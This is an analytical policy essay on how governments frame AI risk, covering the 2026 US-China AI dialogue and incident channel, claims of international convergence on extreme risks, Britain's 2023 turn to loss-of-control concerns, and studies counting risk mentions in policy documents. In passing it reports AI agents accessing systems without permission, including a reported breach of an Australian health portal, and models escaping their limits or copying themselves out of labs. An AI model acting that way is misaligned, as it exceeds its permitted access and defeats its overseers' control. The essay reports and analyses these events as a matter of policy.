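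China and the US held their first AI dialogue in September as part of their trade negotiations, according to China's commerce ministry, cited in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng led it, according to the Taiwanese outlet UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*. Both men handle economic policy. Their standing with their presidents may matter more than technical knowledge at this stage, but officials who bargain over tariffs in the same talks may come to treat warnings about AI as something to trade.

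After Xi's visit to Washington later that month, the two governments published nearly identical sentences with different nouns. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) prints both:

| | White House | Chinese State Council |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Subject | Risks and benefits related to SI | Risks and benefits related to AI |
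| New channel | For SI incidents | For AI incidents |
| Next exchange | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |

The White House said both leaders had agreed to the new term, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). The Chinese foreign ministry did not confirm this, saying only that it "respects the US side's wording", Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* reported.

Washington uses "super intelligence" for the same systems that Beijing calls AI, so the difference in names is fairly harmless. The word "incident", which both sides use, could cause more trouble. According to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026), neither side has said publicly what counts as an incident, who would staff the channel or what should happen after an alert.

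Experts interviewed for VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* suggested different thresholds for sending an alert. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thought a likely trigger would be an AI agent that got into websites or other internet resources in either country without permission. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, expected the governments to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shut down a hospital. If an American company's agent entered a Chinese university's server without permission but did no damage, the United States would send an alert under the first threshold but not the second. Without an alert, Chinese officials who later found the intrusion might take it for espionage.

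Such a case is plausible, since Australia has said that an OpenAI agent breached a government health data portal there. Triolo also pointed out that a government can only pass on what it knows, so both countries would first need to make AI companies report serious incidents at home. In the United States, the Super Intelligence Force had so far promised only procedures for companies to warn the government.

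On 10 November, Bessent said he expected the US and China to share good practice on testing advanced models before release and on keeping people in charge of the technology, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also warned that their approaches "will not always converge". Sharing test methods would still be valuable, because neither country has much reason to trust the other's claim that a model is safe.

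Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent announced that they had agreed on human control of military AI, but he described the agreement in three different ways in one interview, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He said that people should be involved in "any military decisions" the technology makes, that it should not be autonomous for "major military actions", and that no "major military operation" should begin without a person's involvement. The first version would require a person's involvement even when a drone chooses a single target, while the last would let the drone choose alone if a general had ordered the campaign.

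VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the meeting contains the agreement, so nobody can check which version, if any, Xi accepted. The Standard's *Trump says he and China's Xi want moderate AI rules* reports that the Chinese embassy said the countries should make sure that AI "is always under human control", which is compatible with all three versions. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, another Washington think tank, told VOA that there are still too few concrete scenarios of how an AI error could start or widen a war. Without them, officials cannot say which decisions a person most needs to make.

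Trump told Fox News after the meeting that he and Xi both wanted AI rules for safety. In Shenzhen he had called the technology "almost completely good" and rejected "any form of globalist regulation", according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026). The two positions are compatible if each country writes its own rules. In the interview about human control, Bessent also said an American lead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. Both he and his Chinese counterparts may fear AI-assisted hacking, but he blames Chinese models for some of it.

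The governments set the next session for 27 November, according to UDN. Public reports do not make clear whether it took place. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, had told a panel that September's modest results might already be close to the most the relationship would allow.

### Do governments already agree on four extreme risks?

The Strategic Foresight Group, a think tank in Mumbai, is much more optimistic. Its report *The Essential Convergence*, launched in Geneva on 6 July 2026, the first day of the UN dialogue, argues that countries with very different political systems now fear the same few dangers. The Geneva Centre for Security Policy (GCSP), which hosted the launch, republished an opinion article summarising the case, *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* (2026). The article lists four risks: cyberattacks that escalate,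 help with biological and chemical weapons, mass manipulation, and autonomous systems that people cannot reliably control.

The article relies on several kinds of text, and they do not all express a government's view.

| Text | Who issued it | What it supports |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | EU legislators | Binding duties; its code of practice covers all four risks |
| US executive order of June 2026 | President Trump | A voluntary test for hacking ability |
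| Great American AI Act | Two members of Congress | A draft threshold based on computing power |
| SB 53 and the RAISE Act | California and New York | Reporting of serious incidents by companies |
| Safety frameworks | TC260, a Chinese standards committee | Guidance on weapons, cyberattacks and control |
| Testing framework | Shanghai AI Lab and the consultancy Concordia | Tests for extreme risks before release |
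| Frontier framework | G42, an Emirati AI company | More scrutiny as a model's abilities grow |

The last two come from a laboratory and a company. The article counts G42's policy as evidence that the United Arab Emirates has a framework, but Bengio and colleagues list G42 among their industry reviewers. A company's policy may well reflect what its government wants, but it is weaker evidence than a law. The American texts are also weak evidence of the administration's view, because they come from two states and two members of Congress, and the administration's own order tests only for hacking.

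On the first test, the claim is right about cyberattacks and about biological and chemical weapons, which are on the EU, Chinese and American lists. It is weaker on manipulation, because the Trump administration has dropped misinformation from its list of dangers, and China and the EU fear almost opposite kinds of persuasion. The article undermines the claim about loss of control by discussing it under a heading that describes the four risks as undisputed, then calling it the most debated of them.

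The article does not report any government's estimate of how likely any of the four is, so it cannot meet the second test. Its sources also disagree on causes and priorities. In the American order, for example, the expected threat is a human attacker, while the EU code also treats a model's own tendencies as a source of danger. ICT4Peace's *New Report Finds Emerging AI Safety Convergence* (2026), a launch note from a Swiss foundation, describes the approaches countries were adopting as "complementary", which is a more careful word than the article used.

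The think tank suggests a common threshold of 10²⁶ to 10²⁷ computing operations for the most dangerous models. Its president, Sundeep Waslekar, said at the launch that countries "can agree" on it, but they have not yet done so. The EU presumes systemic risk above 10²⁵ operations, so a model trained with five times that amount would face the EU's strictest duties but fall below the proposed threshold.

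Waslekar's practical proposals depend less on agreement about the threat. Waslekar wants countries to adopt a few narrow measures, such as tests before release and incident reports within about 72 hours, much as they did for aviation and nuclear safety. A government that thinks loss of control is very unlikely could still want to know within three days that a foreign model had copied itself out of a laboratory. Governments would still have to agree on what to report, and Washington and Beijing had not publicly done so when they announced their channel.

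## How do framings of AI risk come to be adopted by policymakers?

In March 2023 many AI researchers signed an open letter that asked whether humanity should risk losing control of its civilisation. Less than eight months later, 28 governments and the EU accepted a milder version of that worry at Bletchley Park. Officials can take up such an idea when experts persuade them, when an event makes it vivid, or when they copy it from an earlier document. People who already hold the idea can also get jobs in government. These routes usually overlap, so it is hard to tell how much each one matters.

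### Persuasion by experts

The best experiment on persuasion comes from American state legislatures. In late 2021, Schiff and Schiff worked with an AI think tank to email more than 7,300 legislative offices, assigning each at random to one of six messages (*Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-setting*, 2023). The messages were of three types, each with one version stressing technological competition and another stressing ethics. Some offices received a story, for example about growing competition between the United States and China, or about Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of a facial recognition error. Others received neutral facts with fact sheets. A control group received only background on the think tank and a link to its website.

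The emails also invited legislators to a webinar. The researchers measured engagement by whether anyone clicked through to further material, registered for the webinar or attended it. Compared with the control group, engagement was 28 percent higher among offices sent expert information and 34 percent higher among those sent stories. These are relative increases, so if 100 of every 1,000 control offices had engaged, about 128 would have done so after receiving expert information and 134 after receiving a story. The researchers concluded only that stories worked as well as expert information.

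Legislators were as interested in ethics as in competition, regardless of party (Schiff and Schiff, 2024, *In shaping AI policy stories about social impacts are just as important*). Legislatures with more staff and money engaged more, as did those in states that had not yet legislated on AI.

Because the researchers assigned the messages at random, the messages must have caused most of the difference in engagement. Engagement shows that someone paid attention, but the experiment did not measure whether anyone changed their mind about AI, let alone their vote. An aide may have clicked the link without telling the legislator, and a legislator who thought the China story was exaggerated might have clicked to check it. The experiment also took place a year before the release of ChatGPT, and its two themes were competition and ethics, so it shows little about how legislators and their aides would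 have responded to a warning of human extinction.

Other studies come closer to measuring what legislators believe, but they too have limits. Zelizer's *How Responsive Are Legislators to Policy Information* (2018) noted that there was little direct evidence that information changes legislators' support for a policy, and tested whether it does by giving randomly chosen state legislators research on pending proposals. Those proposals concerned ordinary state business, where legislators can draw on experience they lack with AI. Schiff's *How new issues become polarized* surveyed legislators about AI directly, but only 129 people in 44 states responded.

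Who delivers a warning may also matter. Penn State's *Emails with personal stories may be more likely to catch lawmakers’ attention* describes five trials of emails about drug policy, in which lawmakers clicked more often when the sender told a personal story, but not when the story was someone else's. If that carries over to AI, scientists who say they have come to fear their own work have an advantage over lobbyists who make the same argument. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, told such a story when he left Google in May 2023 to speak freely about the dangers.

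### Dramatic events

In *After Disaster* (1997), the political scientist Thomas Birkland studied "focusing events", sudden, rare and harmful events that the public and officials learn about at the same time. He found that earthquakes did more than hurricanes to advance American policy on reducing disaster damage, partly because an organised community of scientists and engineers had proposals ready after an earthquake. On this account, an event draws attention to a problem, but advocates still have to supply an explanation and a remedy.

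The AI events of 2026 fit this account fairly well. Officials described the danger from Mythos in terms of their own offices' concerns. They had less room to interpret the attack on Hugging Face, because nobody had ordered it. The White House accord followed two months later. The timing suggests that the attack made loss of control a higher priority, but the accord's remedy, an outside audit, came from company accounting rather than research on controlling AI.

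### How loss of control reached Rishi Sunak

Britain in 2023 is a good case for studying how the movement of people into government affects its framing of AI risk. But before these people joined, the government had written in its National AI Strategy of September 2021 that it took the long-term risk of "non-aligned" general AI seriously.

On 22 March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that campaigns on extreme risks, published an open letter calling for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. A week later the British government published a white paper, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*, which left AI to existing regulators and mentioned existential risk only in passing. The government's emphasis then changed quickly.

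| Date in 2023 | Event |
|---|---|
| 13 April | Ian Hogarth, an investor in AI companies, argues in the Financial Times for slowing the race to "God-like AI" |
| 24 April | The government announces £100 million for a taskforce on advanced models |
| 24 May | Sunak meets the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic; Downing Street's account of the discussion mentions existential threats |
| 30 May | The same three executives sign a statement, organised by the Center for AI Safety, that makes reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority |
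| 7 June | Sunak announces a summit on AI safety |
| 18 June | The government names Hogarth chair of the taskforce |
| 26 October | Sunak says in a speech that, in the most unlikely but extreme cases, humanity could lose control of AI completely |

Officials' own accounts suggest that framings of AI risk reach government through appointees, partner organizations and advisers. Hogarth held his view before the government hired him. In his first progress report, in September, he listed the Center for AI Safety among the taskforce's partners and named an advisory board that included Yoshua Bengio, who had signed both the letter and the statement. But the director of GCHQ and a deputy national security adviser were also on the board, so the taskforce was not simply a group of safety researchers who had moved into government.

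Matt Clifford, a technology investor who became one of Sunak's two representatives for the summit, stressed a different danger. In a television interview in June, he warned that within two years AI might be able to kill many people. His examples, biological weapons and cyberattacks, are mostly forms of misuse. Sunak's advisers therefore described the danger in at least two ways, and both appeared in the Bletchley Declaration.

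None of this shows who persuaded Sunak. Within a few weeks, he had heard from company heads, had seen scientists' public statements and could ask his own advisers. Under Peter Haas's theory of epistemic communities, the specialists would have had the most influence. But Sunak also wanted a leading role for Britain in AI, and a safety summit was a way to get it, so he had a reason to welcome the argument whoever made it.

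In Entman's terms, Sunak adopted the researchers' definition of the problem and part of their account of its cause, but not their remedy. His October speech quoted the May statement on extinction, but he also said that people need not lose sleep over the risk and that some experts thought it would never happen. His tone was closer to that of the cautious paper on frontier AI that the Government Office for Science published around the same time. The letter had asked for a pause, but Sunak said that Britain would not rush to regulate and announced an institute to test models.

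Academics with other concerns have also had influence inside government. According to the Stone Center (2024), a research centre on inequality, sociologists played a significant part in steering the Biden White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights towards equity. More than one school of thought can gain influence this way, and which ones do depends on whom ministers appoint.

### Documents that copy earlier documents

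Policymakers can reuse a framing of AI risk without deciding whether it is right. Trump rescinded Biden's 2023 executive order on AI in January 2025, but that autumn California adopted the order's threshold of 10²⁶ training operations in SB 53, its law on frontier models. British officials likewise repeated the same two examples of AI risk from one edition of the National Risk Register in the next.

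Government spending can make a repeated framing harder to reverse. *Talking AI into Being*, by Bareis and Katzenbach, studied the AI strategies of China, the United States, France and Germany. According to a summary in *The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025), all four countries presented AI as inevitable and disruptive, though they described different national futures. Governments then invest based on these promises and need the investments to pay off, so the strategies create a "lock-in". An official who later doubts that AI's advance is inevitable would also have to question that spending.

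Governments also copy a view of their own role. In *Framing governance for a contested emerging technology*, Ulnicane, Knight and colleagues used the concept of policy framing to examine 49 AI policy documents. The documents make the state responsible both for promoting AI and for ensuring that somebody reduces its risks, and they set high expectations for public engagement. Ulnicane and colleagues criticize the documents for being vague about what happens when vested interests capture the process or the public cannot agree.

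### What counts of frames can measure

Both studies interpret how an argument fits together. They are less useful for finding out which dangers governments mention most, because that requires researchers to code a large set of documents consistently.

*Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) is the most relevant recent count. It covers 684 American federal documents, both proposed and adopted, whose last major activity was between January 2020 and 20 January 2026. A language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, scored each document on 24 kinds of risk, giving 1 for no mention, 2 for a mention of no more than a few sentences, and 3 for a clear description of measures against the risk. The researchers chose the model after comparing several with human experts on six documents, which is a small test for a study of this size.

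| Risk | Documents that mention it | Share of all 684 | Documents that treat it in detail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks on AI systems and flaws in their security | 332 | 49% | 73 |
| Competition that leads developers to release unsafe systems | 251 | 37% | 41 |
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 123 | 18% | 40 |
| Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | 112 | 16% | 48 |
| AI that pursues its own goals against people's | 38 | 6% | 10 |
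| Harm from interactions between AI agents | 9 | 1% | 1 |

Attacks on AI systems appear almost nine times as often as AI that pursues its own goals, the category closest to loss of control. The figures cover the period before Mythos and the Hugging Face attack, so repeating the count would be a good way to measure how much those events changed the documents. The categories overlap, since "dangerous capabilities" includes a system's ability to spread copies of itself. Adding the rows would count some documents twice.

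The paper's appendix also swaps the definitions of the cyberattack category and fraud. This is probably just a mistake in the table, but if the language model used the same swapped definitions, the count for cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm would be 160, not 112.

Studies that count concerns in other settings find different ones at the top, partly because the researchers chose different documents. For *Regulating AI*, Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues (2026) ran up to 64 searches for each US state and found 31 states with AI committees, 18 of which had published reports. They coded how deeply each report discussed each benefit and risk, and compared the risks with a published taxonomy. The committees emphasized benefits more than risks, which they usually discussed superficially. The comparison with the taxonomy measures how far legislators differ from researchers, who are not necessarily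 right about which risks deserve more space.

*Meeting the Coming Wave* (2026) covers what members of 33 parliaments said about AI and work. Lost jobs and insecure incomes made up 53.1 percent of the discussion of threats. When members talked about regulation, however, the largest topic was copyright and the creative industries, at 36.1 percent, ahead of protection against job losses at 27.2 percent. The danger legislators discuss most is evidently not always the one they propose the most rules for. The study offers little evidence about catastrophic risk because it covers only debates about work.

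### What word counts miss

Counting mentions of an idea doesn't show whether the writer accepts it. Such a count would treat the White House science council's 2016 report as a document about superintelligence, although the council raised the subject only to set it aside. Terms can also be misleading. Chinese standards officials, for example, used "loss of control" to describe a form of misuse.

Some researchers use language models to identify frames by meaning instead of by keyword. *Concept Navigation and Classification via Open-Source Large Language Model Processing* (2025) gives a model Entman's definition of framing and uses it to classify individual sentences from parliamentary speeches on AI by whether they contain a frame. This method can catch a frame that uses no expected keyword, but it can't easily catch one that a speaker builds up over several paragraphs or one that works by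 leaving out a danger.

Documents also differ in importance. Hung and colleagues gave a narrow proposal the same weight as a major executive order, and they acknowledge that this may distort their results. In *Regulate, Promote, or Study*, Langehennig and Roney found 3,124 AI bills among about 1.45 million state bills. They object that earlier measures of legislative activity counted such bills regardless of what they would do. By that count, a state that passed ten bills to attract data centres would look more active on AI than one that passed a single strict safety law.

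### Three rival visions of AI risk

Oldenburg and Papyshev studied an earlier stage, when advocates work out the stories they want governments to adopt. They use Sheila Jasanoff's term "sociotechnical imaginary" for a vision of a desirable future that a group shares, presents in public and builds into its institutions. They compared how three texts describe the future, society, the role of science, and how much people can still influence.

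Oldenburg and Papyshev argue that three camps in the AI debate each tend to present the future as settled, which leaves less room for gradual, practical regulation. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group that expects extremely capable AI to wipe out humanity by default, wants governments to halt its development or control it strictly. The investor Marc Andreessen, in his 2023 techno-optimist manifesto, sees technology as the solution to every material problem and regulation as an obstacle. The Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), which studies harm to marginalised communities, wants those communities to help shape AI and to be able to refuse it.

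Advocates wrote all three texts, so the study can show what the camps want officials to believe, but not whether officials believe it. One text is also weak evidence of what a whole camp thinks, and the three are of different kinds. DAIR's describes how it does research, so it naturally covers extinction less than a paper written to warn of it. To show influence, the researchers would have to trace particular ideas from these texts into official drafts and check that officials had not found them elsewhere.

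The same difficulty affects broader claims about narratives. Boine, in *How Narratives Are Shaping AI Law and Policy*, argues that narratives are central drivers of AI law because policymakers' beliefs about what AI is determine what they regulate. Her case studies make that plausible. But a politician who already wants a policy can choose a narrative to justify it, and would give much the same speech as one whom the narrative had persuaded.

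### Who has too much influence over officials?

In October 2023 Brendan Bordelon reported in Politico that Open Philanthropy, a foundation financed mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, was funding AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. It funded them through Horizon, which places technical experts in government. Critics feared the fellows would draw officials' attention towards speculative catastrophes and away from harm AI was already doing. Some also suspected that licensing rules meant to prevent a catastrophe would protect the largest AI companies from competitors. Laurie Clarke had made a similar charge in Politico a month earlier about the people around Sunak.

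Horizon responds that it has no policy agenda and that the host offices direct the fellows' work. That answers the charge that a donor instructs the fellows, but the selection of fellows could still favour people with certain views. On the other hand, Congress has few technical staff, and an office without a fellow may rely on company lobbyists instead. Comparing the bills and memos of similar offices with and without fellows would be a fairer test of the fellows' influence than tracing the funding.

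*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), a philosophy paper, argues that policymakers have become more interested in existential risk from AI than the quality of the arguments warrants. It notes that the Future of Life Institute received more than $600 million for work on the subject. The paper challenges recent versions of one of the two leading arguments, that AI systems will tend to seek power whatever their goals. It overstates its case a little by describing the 2023 summit as a response to existential risk, since much of the discussion there concerned misuse. Defenders can also reply that officials do not need to prove AI would cause extinction before testing whether a model escapes its limits, particularly after models have done so.

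People who worry about extreme risk complain of the opposite bias. They think security agencies prefer to focus on dangers that come from a human enemy, and that companies resist rules that would slow them down. They can point to the American hacking test of June 2026, which left out loss of control, and to SB 1047, a California bill on catastrophic harm that the legislature passed in 2024. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it.

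This charge also has reasonable answers. Hacking is easier to measure than loss of control, and the security agencies have knowledge of weapons that civilian researchers lack. Newsom objected that SB 1047 singled out the largest and most expensive models when smaller ones might be just as dangerous, and he signed SB 53 a year later. The industry is not consistently on one side either, since executives can help spread a frame while resisting a particular remedy for the risk. The head of OpenAI signed the extinction statement in 2023, and his company opposed SB 1047 the following year.

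In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and Myers West of the AI Now Institute, which is critical of the industry, argue that AI companies and many safety groups have taken over the public's decision about how much risk is acceptable. They follow Chauncey Starr, an engineer who helped found the analysis of nuclear risk. Starr proposed an upper limit for nuclear power of about 100 deaths a year per million people, equal to the ordinary risks that people already accept. Engineers can work out whether a reactor meets that limit but not whether the limit is right, and Starr thought that in a democracy technologists should estimate a danger and leave the decision about it to others.

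Khlaaf and Myers West's argument is strong against the European code of practice, which lets each company set its own risk tiers. It is less fair to the safety groups, whom they accuse of using an arms race and existential risk to justify faster military adoption of AI. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, for example, uses existential risk to argue for stopping development. Governments could also set a limit on risk themselves, but neither the British risk register nor the American executive order of June 2026 gives a public figure for what chance of an AI catastrophe would be too high, so companies and their advisers still have to choose their own.
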